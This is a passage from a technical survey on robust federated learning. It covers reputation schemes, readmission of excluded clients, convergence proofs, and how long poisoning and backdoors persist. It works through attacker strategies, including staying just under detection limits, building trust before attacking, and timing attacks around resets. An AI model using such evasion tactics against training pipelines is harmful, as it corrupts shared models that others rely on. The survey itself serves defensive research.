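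### Tests with intermittent attackers

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested a score of this kind against attackers that poison 30% of their updates. The server rates each client on how well its update matches its own past updates, how far the update lies from the others in the round, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. A client's reputation rises by 0.05 after benign behaviour and falls by 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so $v = 3u$ and the break-even rate is 25%. The server gives less weight to clients whose reputation is below a threshold and excludes those below half the threshold.

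The main comparison used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Under the on-off attack, the model reached 92.5% accuracy on handwritten digits, 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 83.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Without the asymmetric gains and losses, accuracy was 7.8, 6.8 and 4.6 points lower. The average drop was larger than under any of the three simpler attacks, which supports the idea that slow recovery helps against clients that keep changing their behaviour.

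These attackers probably poisoned updates too often to test how much poisoning the rule would allow. At Shrestha and Joshi's rates for moderate heterogeneity, poisoning 30% of updates would lead to a flag rate of 36%, well above break-even. An attacker that poisoned up to 18% of its updates would keep its trust, but Younesi and colleagues didn't vary how often their attackers poisoned.

It's also unclear how much effect the asymmetric rule had. In the pseudocode, whenever a client trains, the server calculates a new reputation from the three ratings, which overwrites the client's accumulated gains and losses. Clients above the exclusion limit also gain 0.05 in each round they aren't selected. With ten of 100 clients selected per round, a client could gain 0.45 between turns without sending anything. A client below the limit loses 0.15 in each round it isn't selected, and the experiments selected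 only eligible clients. If the software followed the pseudocode, an excluded client would therefore never return, although the method is meant to let temporarily unreliable clients back in.

FLARE did much worse against attackers that imitated honest updates. In an attack called ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), attackers estimate the spread of honest updates and stay within it while pushing the model in a harmful direction. Accuracy fell to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN. In another attack, designed by Younesi and colleagues, each attacker mixes its honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small drift, always in the same direction. Accuracy under this attack was 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.1% on SVHN. Neither attack needs quiet periods, because its poisoned updates are meant to pass as honest ones. The paper also cites high F1 scores as evidence that FLARE detects attackers well, but these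 include scores for runs with no attackers, so they probably measure how well the model classifies images.

A server can keep attackers from earning trust by not keeping score. The filter in *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges each round afresh, and the paper tests it on attackers that each choose in every round whether to poison. The server must know at least two clients that are certainly benign. It projects the round's updates onto the two directions in which they vary most and groups those that lie close together. It then finds the group that contains the known benign clients or lies nearest to them. To avoid losing honest clients with unusual data, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of this group, which connect outlying honest updates to it. The server discards the artificial points before averaging.

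With 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.6% without an attack. When 60% of the clients were malicious, accuracy was between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, while plain averaging reached at most 17% under the same attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows how the filter works and hides its changes in the directions that the projection discards. Accuracy was 97.5% when 10% of clients did this and 94.7% when 60% did.

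In such a system a client returns as soon as it sends an acceptable update, and good behaviour in one round does not give it extra influence in the next. But a failed attack isn't penalised in later rounds, so an attacker may as well try again every round. The tests measured overall accuracy and the quality of news recommendations, neither of which would reveal a backdoor. The system also needs some clients that are known to be benign, which is a strong requirement. A group of hospitals could perhaps vouch for two members, but an operator of millions of phones would find it harder to be sure of any.

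*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) combines the two approaches by multiplying a client's reputation by a score for its current update. Even a client with an excellent record has no weight in a round when its update is far from the rest. In a test where ten clients classified network traffic and seven were malicious, accuracy was 98.7% with both scores, 84.8% with only the score for the current update and 78.5% with only reputation. The researchers warn that attackers may behave well to gain trust before attacking, but they didn't test any that did. The result still shows the danger of relying on reputation alone, which lets bad updates through until the client's score has fallen.

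### Building a reputation first

Some attackers behave well for a while and then misbehave from then on. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, simulated such a worker. It performs well in six training tasks, then uses poisoned or unreliable data with 80% probability in tasks for 30 different organisations. These organisations share their ratings on a blockchain, so the worker can't escape its record by moving to another organisation.

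The basic form of Kang and colleagues' score depends mainly on the share of a worker's past interactions that were good. If every interaction counted equally, the share would take another ten tasks to fall to one half, when the worker would have eight good and eight bad interactions. If the worker had first behaved well for 60 tasks, the fall would take 100 tasks. They therefore give recent interactions more weight, and account for how often each organisation has dealt with the worker.

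In Kang and colleagues' simulation, this weighted score at first fell faster than the scores from two alternative schemes. After 12 iterations, the score from one alternative, a harsher scheme based on the balance of good and bad events, fell faster. Kang and colleagues point out that the harsher scheme produces false positives because it ignores the good histories of workers that make honest mistakes, but they don't report how many. When they excluded every worker with a reputation below a cutoff of 0.45 or higher, all three schemes led to the same model accuracy.

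Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, studied clients that build a reputation to save themselves work. These clients train properly for the first 60 of 200 rounds, then do only a fifth of the local training. The server calculates reputation as

$$r_{t+1} = 0.9\,r_t + 0.1\,E_t$$

where $E_t$ rates the client's latest update, its attendance and the steadiness of its update sizes. In the experiment, the reputations of these clients stayed high until round 60 and then fell sharply. With 40% of clients shirking in various ways, the model reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.4% for plain averaging.

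The study deliberately left out poisoning, so it shows that a running average can expose a lasting drop in effort but not that it can stop an attack. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their system is vulnerable to "reputation masking", in which a client behaves well for long periods and misbehaves only occasionally. They propose having someone inspect clients whose reputation drops suddenly after a stable period. But an occasional attack hardly moves the average. A single rating of 0.30 lowers a reputation of 0.85 to 0.795. An inspector who investigated every drop of that size would spend a lot of time on honest clients.

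The same system also illustrates a conflict between welcoming new clients and stopping those that build trust in order to abuse it. When new clients joined at round 100 with a fixed starting reputation, they needed more than 40 rounds to catch up with the others. Setting their reputation from their first five rounds cut this to 20, but it would also help an attacker that behaved well only for those five rounds.

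### What stricter rules cost honest clients

The usual response to on-off attacks is to make trust recover more slowly. The table shows the effect of raising the penalty for a flag relative to the reward for a clean update, using the two pairs of error rates from Shrestha and Joshi. The third column gives the average number of updates an honest client needs to make up for one flag.

| Penalty ÷ reward | Break-even flag rate | Updates to recover, moderate heterogeneity | Share attackers can poison, moderate | Share attackers can poison, severe |
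|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.2 | 47% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 2.8 | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.9 | 18% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.8 | 12% | Honest clients driven out |
| 9 | 10% | 300 | 0.3% | Honest clients driven out |

An attacker's allowance depends on the gap between the break-even rate and $q$, which also determines how quickly an honest client gains trust. A rule that closes the gap leaves the attacker almost no room but also prevents honest clients from recovering from bad luck. Only a better detector, with a lower $q$ or a higher $d$, can improve both security and honest clients' recovery.

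Reputation can also recover so slowly that training ends first. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021), 100 participants hide who made each update by passing it among themselves before one of them submits it to the server. Each participant's reputation starts at 0 and can rise to 1. A good update adds 0.01, split equally between its maker and the first participant to pass it on. The maker of a bad update loses 0.01.

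In the simulation, 90 participants always sent good updates and ten sent bad ones 80% of the time. One of the bad participants switched to sending only good updates at round 100, and its reputation took about 260 rounds to reach the average for good participants. The reputation of a good participant that turned bad at round 100 took about 160 rounds to settle at the average for bad ones.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues say the slow climb discourages attackers, but a client with a repaired camera would have to make the same climb. A wait of 260 rounds is longer than all of the training in Shrestha and Joshi's experiment or in FLARE's. Every participant in the simulation sent an update every round. If a server selected each client only once in ten rounds, the same number of updates would take about 2,600 rounds. The simulation tracked reputations but not model accuracy, so it doesn't show whether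 such a long wait protects the model better than a shorter one.

A longer memory can help an attacker, because a running average retains good ratings for as long as bad ones. Suppose a client's ratings average 0.85 when it behaves and 0.30 when it doesn't, and the server excludes anyone with a reputation below 0.50. With the memory of 0.9 that Cai and colleagues used, a trusted client that starts misbehaving is excluded after ten ratings, and a client whose reputation has fallen to 0.30 is readmitted after five ratings of good behaviour. With a memory of 0.99, exclusion takes 101 ratings and readmission takes 45. The longer memory makes return harder, but it also gives a trusted client about ten times as long to attack before it is excluded. DROP avoids this because clients can't accumulate trust, although the long-run share that an attacker can poison still depends on the ratio of penalty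 to reward.

Judging clients relative to one another can eliminate the attacker's allowance. *FLAIR* (Sharma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures how strongly each update reverses the direction in which the shared model last moved. If the server assumes that up to $c$ of $m$ clients are malicious, it penalises the $c$ clients with the highest values and the $c$ with the lowest. Each penalised client loses $1 - 2c/m$ trust points, and every other client gains $2c/m$. With 100 clients and $c = 20$, 40 clients lose 0.6 points per round and 60 gain 0.4. A client breaks even if it is flagged in 40% of rounds. Since 40% of clients are penalised each round, a client gains trust only if it is flagged less often than average.

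Suppose that attackers poison every tenth round together, that the server always penalises them when they do, and that in other rounds the penalties fall on everyone at random. The attackers are then flagged in 46% of rounds. Old points fade by 1% per round, so the attackers' scores settle near −6 over a few hundred rounds. Sharma and colleagues turn scores into weights with an exponential function, which gives a client at −6 about 1/400 of the weight of a client at zero. But an honest client whose unusual data got it flagged equally often would end up with the same low weight.

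FedTrident treats repeat offenders more harshly by raising the penalty for consecutive flags, which lowers its break-even rate from 25% to 21%. At the error rates for moderate heterogeneity, an attacker can then keep poisoning 13% of its updates at random, down from 18%, or about 14% if it spaces its attacks evenly to avoid consecutive flags. The extra penalty therefore helps modestly, but it falls hardest on honest clients whose false flags come in runs, such as clients with unusual data.

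Counting every flag over a client's lifetime would be much harsher. Suppose a clean update adds one point, the first flag subtracts three, the second six, the third nine, and so on. With a false-flag rate of 9.7%, an honest client's average score would return to its starting value after about 45 updates and keep falling from there. With a rate of 23.1%, this would happen after about two updates. Letting old flags expire would protect honest clients, but an attacker could then wait for its own flags to expire before attacking again.

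## Do convergence guarantees survive when excluded clients return?

A convergence guarantee can still hold after excluded clients return, even if some of them attack again. SafeguardSGD, a method from 2020, keeps its guarantee even if it readmits all excluded clients at fixed intervals. DynaBRO, from 2024, excludes nobody, and its guarantee holds even when clients switch between honest and malicious behaviour. But both guarantees assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and neither rules out backdoors.

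### What the guarantee promises

Training lowers a model's loss by moving its parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the settings that these proofs cover, each client estimates the gradient from a sample of its data and sends the estimate as its update. A convergence guarantee is a proof that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, so that small steps no longer help. It usually sets an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds,

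$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the loss and $w_t$ is the model in round $t$. In the standard results this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Most proofs assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine and that these are the same clients throughout. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show why the second assumption matters. A server that judges each round separately would get the same result if the clients swapped names between rounds. For any such method, they prove, there are problems on which the error never falls below a constant multiple of

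$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share of clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Attackers can cause this error with small, steady shifts like those in the ALIE attack, which add up over many rounds.

Tracking each client over time would expose the shift, but only if the same clients cause it for long enough. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that if a different set of clients can be Byzantine in every round, the lower bound on the error applies to every method and convergence is impossible. Readmission makes such changes more likely, because a client that was malicious before its exclusion may be honest when it returns, and a returning client that is honest at first may attack later.

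### How memory exposes a steady bias

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced SafeguardSGD, which relies on the fact that random errors partly cancel over time and a steady bias doesn't. Suppose honest gradients vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts each of its gradients by 0.3. The table compares the sums of these deviations.

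| Rounds | Typical honest deviation, $\sqrt{t}$ | Attacker's shift, $0.3t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 120 |

A check on one round will almost never detect the attacker. If the server instead excludes clients whose sums are off by more than four times the typical honest deviation, the shift alone exceeds that limit after about 180 rounds.

In each round, the server does the following:

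1. It divides each client's gradient by the number of clients still included and adds the result to that client's running sum for the current window.
2. It looks for a client whose sum lies within a distance $h$ of the sums of more than half of all clients, and treats that client as the median.
3. It updates the model with the average gradient of the included clients.
4. From the next round on, it excludes every client whose sum is more than $2h$ from the median client's sum.

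In the basic version, exclusion is permanent. The server keeps two sums for each client, one over a shorter window and one over a longer window. The distance $h$ grows with the square root of the window's length, which allows for noise from honest clients. The proof uses the shorter window to show that the loss falls, and the longer window to show that training doesn't stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still go down.

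Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that with high probability the server never excludes an honest client. It may miss an attacker, but only one whose total bias over the window stays within the limit, so a longer window reduces the average bias an attacker can add per round. With $m$ clients, a fraction $\alpha$ of them Byzantine, the number of rounds needed is proportional to $\alpha^2 + 1/m$, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 clients, ten attackers would double the number of rounds needed with no attackers, and 20 would multiply it by five.

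### Readmitting everyone at the end of a window

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also describe a relaxed version that readmits every excluded client at the end of each longer window and restarts detection from scratch. This is the clearest case of mass readmission with a proof.

The proof still works because it treats each window separately. It starts from whatever model the previous window produced, shows how much the loss must fall by the end of the window, and adds up these decreases across windows. The running sums already restart with each window, so the server discards only its list of excluded clients when it readmits them.

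The Byzantine clients must be a fixed minority within a window. A Byzantine client may do anything, including behave honestly, so a client that misbehaves at any point can be counted as Byzantine for the whole window. A client that returns at a reset and waits before attacking therefore doesn't break the guarantee. But attackers that take turns could break it. If ten of 100 clients attack at a time and ten new ones replace them every 50 rounds, more than half will have attacked within 300 rounds.

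Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, put the longer window at around $T^{5/8}$ rounds. For 10,000 rounds of training this is about 320, which would allow about 30 mass readmissions, though the omitted constants could change both numbers considerably. They object that clients have no reason to change their behaviour only at the end of a window. This limitation is serious for faults and break-ins, but less so for readmission, because the server chooses when clients return.

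Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD by training ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them Byzantine. In the variance attack (also called ALIE), the attackers shifted the average by 0.3 standard deviations. Without resets, SafeguardSGD reached about 92% accuracy, slightly above the 91.7% from training on only the honest clients' gradients. Four methods that don't use client histories, including Krum and the coordinate-wise median, reached 21% to 33%.

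The server caught all four attackers within 150 rounds. By round 100, the sums of any two honest clients were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while an honest client and an attacker were at least 12.5 apart. In a similar test, the attackers behaved honestly for the first 250 rounds, or half a pass through the training data. Their sums began to drift as soon as they attacked, so the server still detected them quickly.

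The reset experiment readmitted all excluded clients every three epochs in the one-window version and every six epochs in the two-window version, for a total of 46 and 23 mass readmissions over 140 epochs of training. The model still performed well under the variance attack. If the server caught the attackers as quickly after each reset as it did at the start, they were active for at most 10% of the rounds with the shorter interval and 5% with the longer one.

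These figures are encouraging for an operator who wants to readmit all excluded clients, but the published experiment measured only the harm from readmitting attackers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also expect resets to help by recovering the data of clients that failed temporarily, a benefit the experiment didn't measure.

### Attacks that stay within the limit

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed another attack against SafeguardSGD. Each attacker reverses its gradient and multiplies it by 0.6, which keeps its running sum just inside the limit. The server caught none of the attackers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 68.0% to 60.0%.

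With six honest clients and four attackers, the average update under this attack is (6 − 4 × 0.6) / 10, or 36% of the honest one. Training slows but still moves in the right direction, which probably explains why the loss of accuracy was modest. When the attackers used a factor of 0.7, the version with two windows caught between one and four of them in each CIFAR-10 run, and its best accuracy was 92.1%. The attack with a factor of 0.6 never leads to an exclusion, so no readmission rule would affect it.

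A longer memory would not necessarily have helped. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attacked an earlier algorithm that sums gradients over the whole of training, which gives each client one large allowance for deviation. Their attackers behaved honestly for most of the run and used up the entire allowance in five consecutive epochs by multiplying their gradients by −5, and the algorithm didn't detect them. When the attack began in the first 75 epochs, training broke down completely within one epoch. When it began after epoch 120, accuracy dropped to 11% and never recovered above 40%.

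The allowance grows with the square root of time, so it is almost seven times as large for 140 epochs as for three. Regular windows stop an attacker from saving up that large an allowance, much as DROP's floor at zero does.

### More gradients in place of a longer memory

DynaBRO, the method of Dorfman and colleagues, keeps no record of clients from one round to the next. Instead, it sometimes has them compute many gradients within a round. Averaging $N$ gradients from each client reduces the noise in honest clients' gradients by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, which makes it harder for attackers to disguise their gradients as noise. Doing this in every round would take a huge amount of computation, so DynaBRO uses multi-level Monte Carlo to get nearly the same benefit on average.

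In each round the server draws a random level $J$, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model. The server uses a robust rule such as the median to combine the clients' first gradients into an estimate $g^0$. It does the same with their averages over $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ gradients, then updates the model with

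$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

High levels are rare, but the factor $2^J$ exactly offsets this, so on average the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the one based on the most gradients. The server caps $2^J$ at $T$ and uses only $g^0$ if the draw exceeds the cap. With $T$ = 10,000, the largest usable batch is 8,192 gradients, so the update has the same average bias as if every client had computed that many each round. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that each client computes at most about 20 gradients per round on average. That is practical in a data centre, but a phone may not have the thousands of examples needed for the rare large batches.

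If a client turns malicious partway through a round, the factor $2^J$ can magnify the damage. The server therefore checks whether $g^J$ and $g^{J-1}$ are about as close as they would be with only noise from honest clients. If they aren't, it uses $g^0$ alone.

DynaBRO is consistent with the proof that convergence is impossible when the Byzantine clients change every round, because that proof assumes one gradient per client per round. DynaBRO collects several gradients from each client before the client's behaviour can change, which gives the server a short history within the round.

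The experiments compared DynaBRO, without this final check, with a method called worker momentum. In one test, 17 clients trained on handwritten digits. Eight of them were malicious, and a new set of eight was chosen at random every $K$ rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every $K$ tested, including $K = 5$. Worker momentum with a memory of about ten rounds still worked well at $K = 20$, but with a memory of about 100 rounds it failed at $K = 100$.

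A second test on CIFAR-10 more closely resembled temporary faults. In each round, each of 25 clients had a small chance of becoming malicious for a fixed time, then returned to honest training. Momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO when faults were rare and lasted ten rounds, which would leave about 9% of clients malicious at a time. DynaBRO did much better when faults were longer or more frequent, with about a third of clients malicious at a time.

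### How many bad readmissions can training absorb?

The theorem for DynaBRO limits the average squared gradient to an amount that grows in proportion to

$$\mathcal{V}\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta\gamma}{T}} + \mathcal{V}^2\gamma\,\frac{s}{T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $s$ is the number of rounds in which some client switches between honest and malicious while it is computing that round's gradients. $\mathcal{V}$ is the largest possible noise in an honest gradient, $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $\Delta$ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, and $\gamma$ depends on the aggregation rule and the share of Byzantine clients.

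The first term is the error without switching during rounds. The second term still shrinks to zero as long as $s$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $s$ is around $\sqrt{T}$, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the guarantee is nearly as good as with a fixed set of attackers.

For 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, so training could tolerate on the order of 100 readmissions that each lead to one switch during a round. Ten attackers that each switch ten times would also reach this limit, though several clients that switch in the same round count only once. For 500 rounds, the limit would be about 22. In the earlier example, where long observation left the server 83% sure that a client was benign, one readmission in six would go wrong, so a limit of 100 would allow about 600 readmissions.

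Changes between rounds don't count against this budget. A readmitted attacker that poisons all its gradients from its first round back is one more Byzantine client, and the guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. It also holds for an attacker that switches during a round if the Byzantine share stays below half when that attacker is counted as Byzantine for the whole round. The budget therefore matters most when the share of attackers is close to the maximum the aggregation rule can tolerate.

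The figure of 100 leaves out the theorem's constants, so it is not a safe operating limit. Suppose there are 100 clients, a fifth of them are Byzantine, the aggregation rule's error coefficient is 0.2, and $\mathcal{V}$, $L$ and $\Delta$ all equal 1. With the constants included, the error from switching matches the ordinary error after only two or three rounds with a switch. Such constants are often much larger than necessary, so training might tolerate far more of these rounds in practice. But the theorem establishes only how the budget for them grows with the length of training.

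Another kind of budget limits the size of the corruption. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) adds up the clients' errors in each round, takes the length $c_t$ of the total, and assumes a limit on

$$\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_T^2}$$

By this measure, 100 rounds with an error of 1 use as much of the budget as one round with an error of 10. This measure suits an operator who can limit the size of each returning client's update but can't predict when the client will attack.

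### Is it worth keeping a record of each client?

A defence that judges every round afresh, as EnCAgg does, needs no readmission rule. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, present another example. The server starts from the average of the updates, estimates the probability that each client is benign from its distance to that average, and uses these probabilities as weights for a new average. It repeats this until the result settles. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, which is useful when excluded clients come and go. (As printed, the procedure starts with every probability at 1, and the update formula would then leave them there. The software presumably starts from a different value.)

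In one set of tests, up to nine of 20 clients were malicious and alternated between honest and poisoned updates. On CIFAR-10 with moderately varied data, the method reached 89% accuracy when the attackers reversed and enlarged their updates, while plain averaging reached 13%. Against a backdoor, the method kept the attack's success rate to 8%, compared with 97% for the coordinate-wise median. Krum did equally well on both measures, but Karakulev and colleagues had to specify how many updates it should keep.

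A good detector can easily spot these attacks in a single round. Karakulev and colleagues didn't test the variance attack, which is much harder to detect that way. Better single-round statistics can't fully solve the problem, because Karimireddy and colleagues' proof applies to any method that doesn't use clients' identities and receives only one noisy gradient from each client per round.

Keeping a record also has drawbacks. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision and consider SafeguardSGD's resets sensitive to the choice of settings. They propose worker momentum instead. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, and the server combines these averages robustly. Averaging reduces the noise in honest clients' gradients, so an attacker's steady shift stands out, and the server does not have to exclude anyone.

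With momentum, a repaired client regains its influence gradually. If the running average keeps 90% of its old value each round, bad gradients from before the repair lose nine tenths of their weight in 22 rounds. At 99%, this takes 229 rounds. A malicious client can also exploit the way momentum retains old gradients. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that biases every client's momentum at once, and it needs the identities of the malicious clients to change in only about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds.

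*Robust Distributed Optimization With Randomly Corrupted Gradients* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every client switches at random between trustworthy and Byzantine. The server keeps a limited window of each client's recent gradients, takes their median and averages the gradients closest to it. It then combines the clients' results in the same way and keeps only the direction of the final update. A repaired client's old gradients lose most of their effect once clean ones fill well over half of its window. Any number of clients may be Byzantine at once, but training reaches only the neighbourhood of a solution. The proof also relies on random switching, which describes faults better than it describes an attacker that chooses when to attack.

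A server with its own trustworthy data doesn't need a stable set of honest clients. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) allows the sets of honest and Byzantine clients to change at every step and requires only one honest participant, which can be the server. The server tests whether each gradient lowers the loss on a small trial dataset and ignores any that doesn't. It weights the rest by how much each client's gradients lower that loss now and did in earlier steps. A returning client therefore can't use past trust to get a gradient accepted if it fails the test. The guarantee leaves two errors that more training can't remove, one from differences between clients' data and one from the limited size of the trial dataset.

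### Returning clients and small rounds

Most of these proofs assume that every client takes part in every round. When the server selects only some clients, attackers can by chance make up too large a share of those selected, as in the DROP example. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) shows that even a small risk per round builds up over a long training run.

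Readmitting a few attackers can raise this risk sharply. Suppose ten of 50 clients are malicious and the server selects ten clients per round. If the server has excluded five of the attackers, there is about a 2% chance that attackers will make up at least half of the selected clients in at least one of 100 rounds. Readmitting those five raises the chance to 84%. Maric and Abbas point out that such a round doesn't necessarily damage the model, since that also depends on the attack. They suggest that the server postpone aggregation when too few clients are available.

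*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) avoids unsafe rounds by storing each client's last momentum. The server combines new values from the selected clients with stored values from the rest, so attackers remain a minority in every calculation even if they make up most of the selected clients. The convergence guarantee allows data to differ between clients. In experiments with 20% of clients malicious and only 10% taking part per round, the method was more accurate than the alternatives.

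The proof doesn't cover exclusion, which would raise the problem of what to do with a client's stored momentum. If the server kept using an excluded client's last momentum, the client would still influence the model, but if the server deleted it, the client would have to build up a new value after its return. Stored momentum also becomes less accurate the longer a client stays away, so a client returning from a long suspension shouldn't resume with its old value.

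### Different data and hidden backdoors

The assumption that clients have similar data is a bigger obstacle to using SafeguardSGD and DynaBRO in federated learning. SafeguardSGD can detect attackers because honest clients' deviations cancel out over time. But if an honest client has unusual data, its gradients differ from the others' in a consistent direction and its running sum drifts like an attacker's, so the guarantee that SafeguardSGD never excludes an honest client no longer holds.

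Resets would help such a client only a little. If its data shifted its gradients as much as the variance attack did, the server might exclude it within 150 rounds of each reset. With a reset every 1,500 rounds, the client would take part in about 10% of training. Dorfman and colleagues acknowledge that applying DynaBRO directly to clients whose data differ gives weaker guarantees, and leave a better solution to future work.

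When clients' data differ, excluding and readmitting them can also change the goal of training. Suppose the loss is the average squared distance between a parameter and each hospital's best value, which is 0 for two hospitals and 3 for a third. The loss is lowest at 1 with all three hospitals and at 0 without the third. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) tolerates a different set of corrupt clients in each round, up to a quarter of the total, but notes that there is then no fixed set of honest clients whose combined loss training could minimise. An operator who readmits clients has to decide whose data the final model should fit before a convergence guarantee has a clear meaning.

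None of these theorems rules out a backdoor. They concern the loss on honest clients' training data, which normally doesn't contain the attacker's trigger, so a model with a backdoor can fully meet the guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem. The budget of 100 bad readmissions doesn't cover backdoors either, because it is based on how much switching slows convergence, and a backdoor doesn't have to slow convergence at all.

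## What can a readmitted attacker do to the model, and can it be undone?

If the server limits the length of updates, a readmitted attacker can move the model only a short distance in each round. Honest training usually restores lost accuracy soon after the attacker stops, but a backdoor can last for hundreds of rounds. The server can undo much of the harm if it has kept the right records. The method that uses the fewest resources is often to save a copy of the model just before readmitting a client and restore it if the client attacks.

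### How far can one client move the model?

A server can clip updates, which means shortening any update longer than some limit $C$ to exactly that length. A client with a share $\alpha$ of the average can then move the model in one round by at most

$$\eta\,\alpha\,C$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, a factor that multiplies the average update (1 in plain federated averaging).

Suppose ten clients take part in a round with equal weights, and both $C$ and $\eta$ are 1. An attacker among them can move the model by at most 0.1. If the attacker is on probation with a tenth of the normal weight, its share of the total weight is 0.1/9.1, or 1.1%, and it can move the model by at most 0.011.

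This limit fails if clients can inflate their own weights. Federated averaging weights clients by the number of examples they report. If nine clients report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 900, the attacker gets half the total weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, prevents this by giving every client in a round equal weight.

In one of their tests, on CIFAR-10, the attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round to replace the shared model. The backdoor succeeded 99.4% of the time with plain averaging and never with clipping. In another test, the attackers sent poisoned updates without scaling them up, whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. Clipping reduced the success rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

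Small steps can add up. In the example above, an attacker that takes part in 30 rounds could move the model by up to 3.0 at full weight, or 0.33 on probation, if nothing pushed the model back.

### Why some damage fades and some remains

Honest training counteracts untargeted poisoning because the damage raises the loss on honest clients' data. If an attacker moves a parameter 0.1 away from its best value once, and each honest round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the error falls to 0.035 after ten rounds. If the attacker moves it by another 0.1 every round, the error levels off at 1.0, or at 0.11 if the attacker's updates have only the probation weight.

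Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) saw this kind of recovery with label flipping in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They trained image classifiers for 200 rounds with 50 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and used five clients in each round. When the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model soon recovered and ended up about as accurate as one trained without an attack. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, the model took 50 to 100 extra rounds to converge.

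Honest training counteracts a backdoor less because honest data don't contain the trigger. If a parameter matters only for inputs with the trigger, honest training doesn't move it back, so a push of 0.1 stays at 0.1, and 30 such pushes add up to 3.0.

In 2021, Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC*, gave a mathematical account of this. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the model with and without the attack. After the attacker stops, it changes approximately as

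$$\delta_t = \Bigl[\sum_k p_k \prod_i (I - \beta H_{k,i})\Bigr]\,\delta_{t-1}$$

where $p_k$ is the weight of honest client $k$, $\beta$ is the learning rate of its local training and $I$ is the identity matrix. $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the client's loss curves around the model at its $i$-th local step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten local steps, an error in a direction with a curvature of 1 shrinks by about 10% per round. In a direction with no curvature, it doesn't shrink at all. When attacks were effective, Sun and colleagues found that nearly all of the difference lay in such flat directions.

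Clients whose data cover only a few classes train only part of the model, which leaves more flat directions. Differences between clients' data should make poison last longer, and they did in the tests. The attackers made up half the clients in each round they attacked, and tried to make the model misclassify ten chosen images. With the coordinate-wise median, the effect lasted five or six rounds when clients had similar data and seven or eight when their data differed. When the attackers targeted a single image, the effect lasted more than ten rounds.

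To remove the attack's effect, Sun and colleagues have honest clients add random noise during local training to the parameters whose gradients hardly change. This removed the effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when their data varied, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy on clean data. The method needs no records of past updates, and the server doesn't have to see individual updates. They expect it to work against backdoors too, but these experiments used chosen images instead of triggers.

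### How long do backdoors last?

Dao and colleagues let attackers control 10% of the clients for 300 rounds after the model had converged, then trained for another 300 rounds without attacks. The table shows how many rounds the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% after the attacks stopped. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, which they divided among clients by writer.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, clipping |
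|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 263 | 127 | 48 | 51 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
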